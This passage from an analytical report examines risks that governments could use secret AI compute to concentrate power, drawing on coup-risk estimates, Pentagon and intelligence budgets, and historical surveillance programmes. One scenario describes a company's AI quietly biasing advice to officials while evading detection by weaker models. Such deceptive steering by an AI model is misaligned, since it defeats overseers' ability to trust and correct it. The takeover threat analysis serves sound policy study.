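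Surveillance could also help the executive seize power. Forethought warns that cheap data processing could let a government prosecute its political enemies on an unprecedented scale. A government that can search everyone's records for an offence can pick a person and then look for a charge. If it could jail or frighten enough of the opposition before an election, it could keep power without cancelling the vote.

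### The chance of a coup

When AXRP asked Davidson for the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, he said 10 percent and called the number "very made up". The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives the same figure for the next 30 years. Davidson considers the risk greater in China and Russia, where the executive already has most of the power.

He thought some of the conditions were fairly likely to be met, namely that a few companies would build superintelligent AI, that their chief executives would want more influence, and that the government could take considerable control if it tried. He thought others were less likely, such as an executive deciding to do something egregious and the technical plan then working. If two such steps each had a 40 percent chance, the chance of both would be 16 percent, which he considered roughly in line with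 his estimate. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a company leader and a president could each attempt a coup.

The estimate therefore includes coups by companies and does not isolate what secret state compute adds. It also cannot be checked against past cases, because no one has ever staged an AI-enabled coup. It shows that a researcher who has studied the problem closely takes it seriously, but it cannot be used for any finer comparison.

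A coup takes weapons and people as well as software, but Davidson thinks that control of a tenth of a country's military AI might be enough if the other systems did nothing in a crisis. The argument relies on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most soldiers want to avoid fighting their own side, so they join whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that the army is already with them. If no one contradicts them, the army joins them. Small forces can succeed this way. According to figures that Forethought cites, sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981.

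These examples come from countries with much weaker institutions than the United States. American soldiers expect one another to uphold the Constitution, and Davidson accepts that a minority cannot win when the majority knows it is united. As long as human soldiers control most of the weapons, a secret data centre is of little use in a military coup. This objection is weaker for an executive coup, because a sitting president already commands the security forces and mostly needs officials to keep complying. Software that replaces reluctant officials would therefore help even before robot soldiers existed.

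Competition between AI suppliers also offers some protection. Davidson thinks two separate labs would provide much of the benefit, because each could use its AI to audit the other's, and one lab's AI could have the power to shut down a robot controlled by the other's. This works well against hidden loyalties, which two rival labs are unlikely to share, but much less well against a president who openly asks both for obedient systems. Davidson expects labs competing for government business to be in a weak position to refuse.

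Soldiers and officials would probably also notice a planned coup, but that might not prevent it. A lab could hardly tell its whole workforce to keep quiet about a coup, as Davidson says, and the same must be true of a large government agency. A president who demands loyal AI on supposedly legitimate grounds, though, has little to hide. Staff could know exactly what was happening and disagree about whether it was wrong, and those who objected might lose their jobs to the new systems. On a classified project, fewer people would know, and each would risk prosecution by telling others. The protection that people provide is greatest early on, while the government still needs them to install and test the systems, and it shrinks as the systems replace staff.

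### Losing power gradually

Hadshar thinks focusing on coups may miss an equally serious danger. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, she describes three processes that could reinforce one another. People could use AI to seize control of institutions, automation could make a small group rich enough to bypass those institutions, and most people could lose the ability to understand what was happening and organise against it.

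The argument is partly economic. Governments need productive citizens who pay taxes. If AI did most of the work and AI companies supplied most of the revenue, governments would have less reason to care what voters wanted. Hadshar compares this to the "resource curse" in autocracies that depend on oil. Davidson argues similarly in his own interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that democracy has been the exception in history and that AI could remove the competitive advantage countries now gain from healthy, empowered citizens.

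In an interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi that she did not expect Americans to lose the right to vote. She imagined elections would continue, with biased AI systems helping parties choose candidates, and whoever promised the most generous state benefits would win. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs would decide foreign policy and investment among themselves. Many voters might be content because they were getting richer.

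Her scenario for 80,000 Hours gives secrecy a larger part. The US government, afraid of falling behind China, puts all American AI development under a classified council of officials and lab executives. One company provides the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking that company's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal is quietly dropped. The company's AI has been biasing the advice in the company's favour, but less advanced models cannot detect this. The company gains this influence without a coup, and the president stays in office.

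This is harder to assess than a coup because there is no single event to forecast, and early signs could look like ordinary lobbying or corruption. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI stopped improving, she would worry only about moderate concentration of the kind seen before. She also takes seriously the objection that almost everybody would lose from extreme concentration, including many people who are powerful now. She thinks they might still fail to stop it if change came too fast, if a war or mass unemployment distracted them, or if rising wealth made them willing to accept it. However, strong commercial competition could keep good models widely distributed, and AI could make governments more transparent.

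The danger of secret state compute depends largely on who else has comparable AI. Hadshar wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists to have frontier models, so that the executive is not alone in being able to use them to understand events. If only the executive had them, Congress could keep all its legal powers and still be unable to follow what the agencies were doing.

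## What budgets and contracts show about who holds the computing power

The American government mostly rents the computing power behind its classified AI. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for enough money to build large computing systems of its own, but by early December Congress had not provided it. Amazon will own the largest expansion of computing power announced for government customers.

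### The $46 billion request

The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requested $46.0 billion for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure" in the year beginning 1 October 2026, almost as much as the $47.0 billion requested for all the munitions in the same document. Officials complained that the armed forces had been buying clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, piecemeal and paying too much for them. They wanted regional computing centres in the United States and abroad, with a "strategic training core" and sites beside the headquarters that direct military operations, as well as small data centres in containers for use in the field.

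News reports have mostly covered pieces of this request. The line items add up as follows.

| Type of money | Office that would receive it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Office of the Secretary of Defense | $29.5 billion |
| Procurement | Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's shared networks | $4.2 billion |
| Operation and maintenance | Defense Information Systems Agency | $12.3 billion |
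| Total | | $46.0 billion |

The first line matches the $29.5 billion "AI Arsenal" that DefenseScoop reported. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* covers the second. Both are parts of the $46.0 billion, so adding either to that total would count money twice. DefenseScoop also linked the AI Arsenal money to a new National Security Investment Fund. The Pentagon's table lists that fund in the same budget line but counts its $1 billion outside the $46.0 billion.

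The AI Arsenal is the part most clearly meant to be government-owned, and a Pentagon official described it that way to DefenseScoop. The Pentagon plans to build hardened, SCIF-accredited data centres at several sites while buying the first chips for them. Ownership of the rest is less clear. The Pentagon uses "sovereign" more loosely than Defence Blog, which took it to mean computing power that the government owns and controls outright. The Pentagon's overview includes investment in "specific contractor owned contractor operated capabilities", but gives no amount. The $12.3 billion for operation and maintenance is the most likely source of money for rented capacity, because such funds normally pay for services, electricity and staff, but the Pentagon could also spend it all on running its own machines.

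A contractor-run data centre would make the Pentagon depend on the company that runs the machines instead of the company that made the model. This weakens the request as evidence for the "check on private labs" argument.

Other agencies might use the new machines too. The Pentagon described the plan as "Joint and Interagency", and an official told DefenseScoop that the infrastructure would support AI throughout the federal government. The Pentagon has not said which agencies would have access. Sharing would save money, but it could also give agencies with powers inside the United States access to computing power that Congress had funded as a military expense.

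The Pentagon discloses much less about a separate $2.4 billion request for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", listed in the research budget under "Multi-Domain Joint Operations". Its only public explanation is that the money will "accelerate disruptive capabilities", with the details available at a higher classification. Outsiders cannot tell whether the money would buy software, weapons or more chips. The Pentagon did explain a smaller request of $500 million, which would help automate cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance.

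### Where the money stands

The whole $46.0 billion was part of a $350 billion package that the Pentagon hoped to get through reconciliation, the procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by simple majority. The Congressional Research Service lists AI, drones and the Golden Dome missile shield among the administration priorities for which the Pentagon sought money this way. Without reconciliation, the AI request had little other funding. Defence Blog found that the $4.2 billion line had received nothing in the previous two years and had no money in the column for regular appropriations.

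The package ran into trouble early. In July the House passed a regular Pentagon spending bill of more than $1 trillion and a blueprint for a reconciliation bill to fund the war with Iran (McDaniel, 2026, *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars*). But the blueprint offered only $73 billion for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies together (Sivak and Touchberry, 2026, *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push*). The AI infrastructure request alone would have taken more than three-fifths of that.

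By November, Congress was almost certain not to approve the full $350 billion. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, told an audience at the Hudson Institute on 18 November that it was not going to happen, according to The Hill's *Top Republican says $350 billion defense reconciliation topline is ‘not gonna happen’* (2026). He thought any surviving bill would have to be "skinnied down" to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). A bill limited to that purpose would not fund new data centres.

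Republicans had also just lost the midterm elections. Santaliz (2026) reported in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* that House Republicans said the Senate's plan could not pass without spending cuts to pay for it. They had 16 days left in session before Democrats took over the House. Senate leaders still called reconciliation an option. Five days later, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, thought Congress was "out of time" for it.

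The Senate could have rescued the AI request by moving it into the regular budget. In November its appropriators did this for nearly $69 billion of the package, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of their bill. The largest items were elsewhere:

- $40.6 billion for new multi-year munitions contracts
- $9.4 billion for Golden Dome
- $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters
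- $3 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, which works on drones

If all of this counts towards the $69 billion, only about $10 billion remains for the rest of the original package, so the Senate bill cannot fund the $46.0 billion in full. It might fund a small part, but AI infrastructure was clearly not the committee's priority.

The senators also objected to paying for lasting programmes with one-off money. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, they pointed out that stopgap spending bills do not extend programmes funded through reconciliation, and that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the government had committed only half of the defence money in it. One-off funding suits data centres badly because it can buy the chips, but electricity and staff cost money every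 year and the chips go out of date quickly.

On 3 December Senate leaders were preparing to combine a stopgap bill with the annual defence policy bill before government funding ran out on 11 December. The full-year defence budget was still unsettled, according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. A defence policy bill can authorise a programme but does not fund it, and stopgap bills normally forbid new programmes. Congress could still fund some of the AI plan in 2027.

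Control of spending is one of Congress's main forms of oversight, but this episode is weak evidence that it restrains secret AI. Rogers, Coons and the House Republicans raised objections about debt, war costs and timing that would have applied equally to a request unrelated to AI.

### The spy agencies and Amazon

The White House approved the intelligence agencies' $9 billion request in May 2026, though the public could not follow all of its progress through the government. The request may overlap with the Pentagon's, because much of the intelligence budget is hidden inside the Pentagon's budget. Adding the two requests together could therefore count some of the money twice.

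The agencies are short of modern chips partly because of how they buy computing power. In 2013 the CIA gave Amazon a contract worth about $600 million to build a private cloud for the intelligence agencies. Amazon opened a Top Secret region (a group of linked data centres) the following year and added a Secret region in 2017. The CIA later gave contracts to Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM too, but the agencies still run their classified models mainly on Amazon's networks.

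In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for American government customers, starting construction in 2026. It expected to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. The industry uses the electrical power a data centre can draw, here given in gigawatts, as a rough measure of its computing capacity. GovCloud handles sensitive work that is mostly unclassified, and Amazon did not publish how much capacity each region would get, so the classified share could be anything from modest to most of the total.

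Amazon raises the money for its $50 billion data centre programme, owns the data centres and recovers the cost from agencies that pay for what they use. Congress sees these payments as part of ordinary operating budgets and never has to approve the programme itself. Secret state compute can therefore grow a great deal while the request for government-owned compute is stalled.

Relying on Amazon for computing power is awkward for supporters of a state check on private AI. The government decides who may use the classified regions and sets the security rules, but Amazon controls the hardware and decides when to replace it. Amazon has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so the intelligence agencies' main supplier owns part of the lab that the Pentagon has broken with. That gives the agencies a reason to want a second supplier, or machines of their own, even if Amazon has never threatened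 to withdraw.

### Private data centres on military land

A data centre on a military base may not belong to the military. The Army has invited private developers to build data centres on its bases, and the Air Force offered land at five of its own in October 2025. Federal law lets the armed services lease out land they do not currently need if the tenant pays at least the market rate, in cash or in kind. The developer typically pays for the building, owns it and finds customers. The service might take its rent as money, electricity or computing time.

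A data centre on military land could be a commercial facility serving mostly commercial customers, or it could include a classified section that the military rents. The lease would show who built it, but outsiders would need the tenant's contracts with its customers to learn who uses its computing power.

Congress has shown some interest in these projects. In June 2026, House appropriators added language to their defence spending bill requiring scrutiny of data centres proposed for military bases, according to Picon (2026) in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*.

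### What $46 billion would buy

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion, about $35 billion of which went to Nvidia. He also said ten gigawatts was equivalent to four to five million GPUs. The midpoints of these ranges give roughly $55 billion and 450,000 GPUs per gigawatt.

| Money | Amount | Capacity | GPUs |
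|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon request, if all of it went on construction and chips | $46.0 billion | 0.84 GW | 376,000 |
| Its two procurement lines | $33.7 billion | 0.61 GW | 276,000 |
| AI Arsenal alone | $29.5 billion | 0.54 GW | 241,000 |
| Spy agencies' request | $9 billion | 0.16 GW | 74,000 |

The second row is the most realistic for the Pentagon, since the operation and maintenance money would have to cover running costs. Even that estimate is probably too high, because hardened buildings with SCIF accreditation cost more than ordinary ones, field containers house chips inefficiently, and newer chips are more expensive (though each also does more work). Still, 276,000 GPUs would be more than a hundred times the number of superchips in Venado, the Los Alamos supercomputer.

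The Pentagon's planned computing capacity looks small next to that of the AI companies. OpenAI reported that it had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, up from 0.6 the year before. The Pentagon's two procurement lines would buy about a third of OpenAI's 2025 capacity, and would take years to build while OpenAI kept growing. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that a single deal with Google would bring it well over a gigawatt during 2026.

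The cloud companies are even further ahead. Amazon told investors in October 2025 that it had added more than 3.8 gigawatts of power in twelve months, about six times what the Pentagon's procurement money would buy. In February 2026 it forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, or $46 billion roughly every twelve weeks.

These comparisons are slightly inexact, because Amazon's gigawatts serve ordinary websites as well as AI, and OpenAI splits its capacity between research and serving hundreds of millions of users. But these differences are too small to close the gap. Under published plans, the American government would not come close to matching one leading lab, let alone holding a majority of the country's AI computing power.

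### Whether the government could train its own model

A smaller fleet could still be large enough to train a powerful model. An Nvidia Blackwell chip can perform about 2.25 quadrillion operations a second in a number format that labs commonly use for training, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, if the Pentagon put a quarter of its 276,000 chips in one place and ran them for 90 days, they would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is close to what the research group Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4, a leading model that xAI released in July 2025. The entire fleet could perform four times as many operations in the same time.

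Labs now rarely disclose the size of their training runs, and the best models of late 2026 may have needed more computation than this. The Pentagon could narrow that gap by running its chips for longer. A shortage of chips alone would therefore not prevent the government from training a model at or fairly near the frontier. Its request for a "training core" suggests that officials want to train something.

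Other obstacles would probably stop the government from training a large AI model of its own. The planned data centres are spread over many sites, some of them abroad, and chips in different places are hard to use for one training run. Developing a model also takes far more computing power than the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024 went on experiments, including attempts that never became products. The government would need researchers who know which experiments to try, and it has trouble hiring them. It would also have to take chips away from the analysts and commanders waiting to use them.

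The most likely use is therefore running models that companies have trained and adapting them with classified data. The plan provides ample computing power for that work. It would make the armed forces less dependent on rented machines and let them keep running a finished model if a supplier's cloud became unavailable. But they would still depend on the labs for each new generation of models, unless they settled for an openly published one.

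The same calculation is relevant to the fear that a government could have exclusive access to a powerful model. A government with less computing power than the labs would struggle to secretly build a model much stronger than theirs. It could more easily persuade or compel a lab to hand one over, and 74,000 modern chips would be plenty to run it for a small group of officials. A low figure for government-owned computing power is therefore reassuring only about the risk that the government builds such a model itself.

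### What the records cannot show

The public intelligence budget gives little more than a yearly total, so there may be other, undisclosed requests like the $9 billion one. Even the Pentagon cannot fully account for its own spending. It failed its ninth audit in November 2026, according to Newsroom America, and does not expect a clean audit before 2028.

Contracts fill in some of the gaps, but their headline values are easy to misread. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a joint cloud contract worth up to $9 billion for classified and unclassified work. That figure is unrelated to the spy agencies' $9 billion. It is also a ceiling, so the Pentagon could spend much less without breaking the agreement. The companies compete for each order.

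Neither budgets nor contracts show what the computers are used for. The invoice for a new data centre's GPUs would be the same whether they planned supply convoys or searched intercepted messages. The size of a purchase is also a poor clue, because reading every private message that Americans send would take about 500 chips by the earlier estimate, or less than 0.2 percent of the 276,000 that the Pentagon's procurement money could buy. At the price used above, those chips and their share of the building would cost about $60 million, which is less than the $100 million to which the Pentagon's overview rounds its AI request.

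Control over the models is even harder to determine from spending, because it depends on licence terms, which budget tables don't include. Any limits on using Americans' data also depend on those terms.

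## What earlier secret state programmes show

Four earlier American cases show what officials did with secret capabilities: atomic energy after the Second World War, the Cold War interception of telegrams and the related watch lists, the warrantless surveillance that began in 2001, and the bulk collection of phone records. Congress oversaw atomic energy through a committee with unusually strong rights to information. In the three surveillance cases, the executive branch mostly decided which outsiders would know.

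### Atomic energy and the Joint Committee

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942. More than 100,000 people worked on it at its peak, most of them without knowing what they were making. Only a handful of congressional leaders learned its purpose before President Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima in August 1945. Even before the Army took over, the physicist Leo Szilard reportedly led colleagues to hold back results that might have helped Nazi Germany, according to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025).

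The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned the project into a lasting state monopoly. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, owned the country's fissionable material and the plants that made it. Information about nuclear weapons became secret as soon as anyone produced it, without an official having to classify it. Mark and Scher think the Act could be a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research. But they warn that courts presume bans on publishing such research to be unconstitutional unless the threat is direct, immediate and irreparable.

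The Act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives from both parties. The commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". In 1954 Congress extended that duty to the Pentagon and required every other agency to answer the committee's questions about atomic energy. Unlike other joint committees, the committee could send bills to both chambers. It also came to control the authorisation of the commission's spending, so the commission risked its budget if it withheld information.

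In late 1960 some of its members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. At one base they found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, guarded by a lone American sentry with a rifle. Their report helped persuade President Kennedy to order coded locks on such weapons in 1962. The members could see the problem because they had the right to enter the base, and they had brought someone who could suggest a technical remedy.

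But the committee was also one of the strongest supporters of the programme it oversaw. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and most of the commissioners agreed with them. The committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, lobbied Truman to build it anyway, and Truman agreed. Later the committee pressed for more reactors than the commission wanted. By the 1970s critics saw the committee and the commission as partners in promoting nuclear power, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

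Some secrets also outlasted the committee. Between 1945 and 1947, government-funded doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them what it was. Officials kept papers on human experiments secret partly because they feared lawsuits and bad publicity. A House subcommittee described the injections in a 1986 report that attracted little attention, and in 1993 a New Mexico newspaper identified several of the victims. Even a committee with a right to information may not ask about everything, and the public may not hear the answers.

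### SHAMROCK and the watch lists

No committee of this kind oversaw the NSA or the Army unit that came before it. From August 1945 to May 1975, they obtained copies of international telegrams from three American companies in an operation called SHAMROCK. The fullest account is *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, by the Church Committee, the Senate committee under Frank Church that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976.

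During the war, censors were allowed to see all international messages. As the war ended, two Army officers went to New York to ask the telegraph companies to keep supplying foreign governments' telegrams. ITT refused "very definitely and finally". After Western Union agreed conditionally, the officers went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse. ITT gave in. The companies' lawyers had advised against taking part, and executives feared that the telegraph workers' union would expose them.

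The companies wanted legal protection, and in 1947 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, assured two of them that they would not face prosecution under the current administration. The next year his office asked Congress to change the law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill in closed session, but not unanimously, and Forrestal's representative did not want a debate on the Senate floor. The bill did not pass. The interception continued, and the companies apparently sought no assurances after 1949.

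While the telegrams arrived on paper tape and microfilm, there were probably too many for the government to search by content. RCA began using magnetic tape in the early 1960s, and by 1964 the NSA could sort RCA's messages by computer and pick out those of named Americans. The companies never asked what the agency was extracting and were never told.

From the early 1960s, other agencies occasionally gave the NSA names of Americans for its watch lists. In October 1967 the Army asked the NSA to look for foreign influence on the peace and "Black Power" movements, and the lists grew quickly. About 1,200 Americans appeared on the civil disturbance list over the next six years, roughly 950 of them at the FBI's request. The NSA sent other agencies about 2,000 reports, but the Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for the protesters.

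The NSA hid the watch lists, code-named MINARET from 1969, more carefully than its ordinary spying. When it intercepted a message between two Americans, it left its own name off the report, gave the report no serial number and kept it out of the regular files. Most of the messages were personal and innocuous, so the Church Committee attributed the extra secrecy to the targets being American.

The NSA's lawyer argued that no statute limited its interceptions and that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, did not apply to foreign intelligence. No court tested these arguments. At least two attorneys general and two defence secretaries knew in general terms that the agency was monitoring Americans, and none stopped it. The NSA ended its watch lists in 1973, after the Supreme Court had required warrants for domestic security wiretaps and a criminal case threatened to expose the practice.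 Prosecutors dropped the case to keep the practice secret.

SHAMROCK continued until investigators were close to uncovering it. In May 1975 the Church Committee found a hint of it in papers from another inquiry. The committee had assigned only two people to the NSA. One of them, Snider, recalls in the memoir *Unlucky SHAMROCK* being 30 and new to foreign intelligence at the time. Newspapers published fragments of the story that summer, and the NSA gave the committee its first detailed briefing in September. Church read the findings into the public record on 6 November, over the executive branch's objections. The following March the NSA produced another file, which a junior employee had been keeping.

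The Senate and the House each set up a permanent intelligence committee. Epsley-Jones and Frenzel, in *The Church Committee Hearings & the FISA Court*, trace the FISA court to the same hearings. Congress created the court in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which generally required the government to get a judge's order before wiretapping for intelligence inside the United States.

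### Warrantless surveillance after 2001

In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept international calls and emails without that court's approval if it had reason to think that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or a related group. The NSA also collected metadata, which is information about a communication, such as the numbers involved and the time. Bush renewed the programme about every 45 days, each time relying on an intelligence assessment of the terrorist threat. Staff called these assessments the "scary memos", according to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a joint review by the inspectors general of five agencies.

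For the programme's first year and a half, its legal case rested on the work of one Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo. He argued that FISA could not limit the president's power to conduct searches that protect national security. Yoo's own supervisor did not know about the programme. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, approved it on the day he learned of it. The NSA's lawyers asked to see Yoo's opinion, but the vice-president's counsel only read them a few paragraphs over a secure telephone, according to a draft report by the NSA Inspector General that leaked in 2013. Most of the staff operating the programme could not see the president's order, which was a main cause of two early violations of the order.

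Yoo left in May 2003. His successors found that he had omitted a section of FISA that allows 15 days of warrantless wiretapping after a declaration of war, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. They also found that he had described some of the NSA's activities inaccurately. By March 2004 they were refusing to approve parts of the programme.

Ashcroft was then in intensive care. On 10 March the White House counsel and chief of staff took the renewal to his hospital bed for him to sign. Ashcroft told them he shared the legal concerns and that his deputy, James Comey, was now in charge. Bush renewed the programme the next morning without the Justice Department's approval. Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign, and on 17 March Bush dropped or changed the activities the department objected to.

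This is the best evidence in the four cases that officials can restrain a secret programme from within. Mueller had leverage because FBI agents had to follow up the leads and he was ready to withdraw his agents. But the revolt came 29 months after the programme began and changed only part of the programme. The public heard nothing until the *New York Times* reported the wiretapping in December 2005, having held the story for about a year at the administration's request.

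Congress and the courts knew something about the programme from early on. The NSA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed four leaders of the intelligence committees that October, and gave members and staff 17 briefings before the newspaper story. He recalled that nobody told him to stop. At an emergency meeting in March 2004, the White House counsel recorded that congressional leaders agreed the programme should continue, but several of them later denied this. The presiding judge was the only FISA court judge who knew about the programme until January 2006.

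The reviews give little support to fears that the NSA used this programme against political opponents. The NSA's inspector general found no intentional misuse. The reviews also don't support the largest claims for the programme's value, since the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that it generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. The government moved the wiretapping under FISA court orders in 2007. In 2008 Congress gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed for the part of the programme he acknowledged.

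### Bulk phone records

The NSA's collection of Americans' phone records continued after the scandal. It began under the same presidential orders in 2001 and covered the numbers people called, when they called and for how long, but not what they said. *USA Today* reported in May 2006 that the agency was collecting the records of tens of millions of people, but the government would not confirm it. That month the FISA court began ordering phone companies to hand over the records.

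The new legal basis was Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that almost everyone's records were relevant because analysts needed the whole collection to find links between suspects. The court renewed its order about every 90 days, according to a summary reproduced in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014). By mid-2013, 14 judges had approved the programme a total of 34 times. The judges heard only from the government, and the court did not publish a full opinion on the programme's legality until after the leak.

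The NSA also misdescribed its own system to the judges. In early 2009 they learned that the agency had been checking incoming records every day against a list of nearly 18,000 phone numbers, only about a tenth of which met the court's standard. The NSA explained that no single person there had fully understood how the system worked.

The congressional intelligence committees knew about the programme, and other members could read about it under restrictions. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned publicly in 2011 that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules prevented them from explaining it. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the court order to journalists.

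The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency in the executive branch, then reviewed the programme. It concluded in 2014 that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, which also conflicted with another federal law on communications privacy. Two of the five members dissented on the programme's legality, according to PogoWasRight's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report says NSA bulk metadata collection*. The board found no case involving a terrorist threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court also ruled that the statute did not permit the collection. Congress passed the USA Freedom Act the next month, and bulk collection under Section 215 ended that November. After that, the phone companies kept the records, and the government needed court approval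 for narrower requests.

### How long the secrets lasted

The table shows the time from the start of each activity to its first substantial public disclosure. It lists the plutonium injections separately from the bomb project, and the watch lists separately from SHAMROCK.

| What the state held or did | Outsiders who knew | Legal theory | Secret period | Who disclosed it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
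| Atomic bomb project | A few congressional leaders | President's war powers | 1942 to 1945: 3 years | President Truman | 1946 Act and Joint Committee |
| Plutonium injections | No outside body known to have reviewed them | None made public | 1945 to 1986: 41 years | House subcommittee, later a newspaper | Presidential inquiry, apology and compensation |
| SHAMROCK telegrams | Some company executives; two committee chairmen in 1948 | Foreign intelligence needed no warrant | 1945 to 1975: 30 years | Newspapers and Church Committee | FISA, its court and intelligence committees |
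| Watch lists of Americans | None known | The same | 1967 to 1975: 8 years | Church Committee | The same |
| Warrantless wiretapping | Phone companies, a few members of Congress, one judge at a time | President's wartime powers | 2001 to 2005: 4 years | *New York Times* | Court orders, then broader legal powers |
| Bulk phone records | Phone companies, FISA court judges, intelligence committees | President's powers, then Section 215 | 2001 to 2013: 12 years | Edward Snowden | USA Freedom Act |

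The more recent secrets came out sooner, but this does not show that secrets are getting harder to keep. A programme that began in 2005 and stays hidden for 30 years would still be secret in 2026, so a list of recent cases can include only those that came out quickly. The table also cannot show how often governments abuse secret powers, because it leaves out undiscovered programmes.

In several cases, the legal argument failed when more people examined it. Justice Department lawyers doubted the watch lists as soon as they learned of them in 1973, Yoo's successors rejected parts of his work, and the oversight board and the appeals court both rejected the government's interpretation of Section 215. More readers did not always help, since 14 judges had accepted that interpretation, though they had heard no opposing lawyer.

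Disclosure also did not reliably reduce the government's powers. The inquiries of the 1970s and the Snowden leak led to limits, while the 2005 story eventually led Congress to authorise much of what the NSA had been doing. That could be a reasonable democratic outcome, because Congress voted openly on the new powers. The years of secrecy still matter, because the people being watched could not object to the surveillance or vote on it.

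None of the four cases ended with the executive seizing power. The closest link to a president's domestic politics is probably the Huston plan of 1970, a White House proposal to expand spying on domestic dissent. The plan would have lengthened the watch lists, and it described the information the NSA was already providing as particularly useful to the White House. Still, Presidents Johnson and Nixon both left office while the NSA was copying telegrams, and Nixon resigned under pressure from Congress and the courts.

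This is mildly reassuring, but four cases are weak evidence about a rare event. If every such programme had a one-in-ten chance of ending in a seizure of power, there would be about a two-in-three chance that none of the four did. These programmes also didn't pose the main danger in Forethought's account of AI-enabled coups, because none could have replaced the soldiers and officials a president needs.

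### Fewer people would need to know

SHAMROCK stayed secret for so long partly because few people understood it. Only the NSA's director, his deputy and one manager were responsible for it, and two people held the manager's job between 1952 and 1975. The couriers did not know what the agency took from the tapes. As far as the deputy director knew, no president after Truman was aware of the operation.

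The surveillance that began in 2001 needed far more people. The NSA Inspector General found that the government had cleared 3,033 people for it by January 2007. Of these, 2,863 worked for the NSA, the CIA or the FBI, and 74 were from Congress or the FISA court. Analysts had to write up targets and read intercepts, and agents had to follow the leads, but AI could do much of this work.

A rough calculation shows how much the number of people who know a secret might matter. Suppose each person has a one in 10,000 chance of exposing it in any year, independently of the others. With 3,000 people, the secret has an even chance of coming out within about 2.3 years. With 30 people, that takes about 230 years. The rate is invented, and real people do not act independently, since one troubled official often confides in another. An outside inquiry can also uncover a secret without a leak, as happened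 with SHAMROCK. But cutting the staff by a factor of 100 would still remove most of the people who might talk.

SHAMROCK's analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month by the 1970s. Reading them at one a minute, seven hours a day, would take about 17 people. A cheap Google model could read them for about $10 a month at the 2025 price used earlier, assuming each telegram takes 100 tokens, plus 500 tokens of instructions and a 20-token assessment. The money saved would be trivial for an intelligence agency, but about 17 fewer people would know what the government was reading.

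AI could also make old collections more revealing, much as magnetic tape did in the 1960s. An agency with years of stored messages could ask a model new questions about them without collecting anything more, so phone companies and the courts that review requests for new data might not notice.

A government with few staff and all its own chips would still need phone and internet companies to supply much of the data. Those companies could refuse, although ITT's refusal in 1945 lasted only three days.

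A secret programme would be harder to investigate afterwards if few people had been involved. The inspectors general interviewed about 200 people for their 2009 review, and the Church Committee relied heavily on the memories of NSA staff because the agency had destroyed its watch-list reports from before late 1969. The records that AI systems leave could partly make up for having fewer witnesses, but an agency could delete them or set the system up to keep none.

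## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

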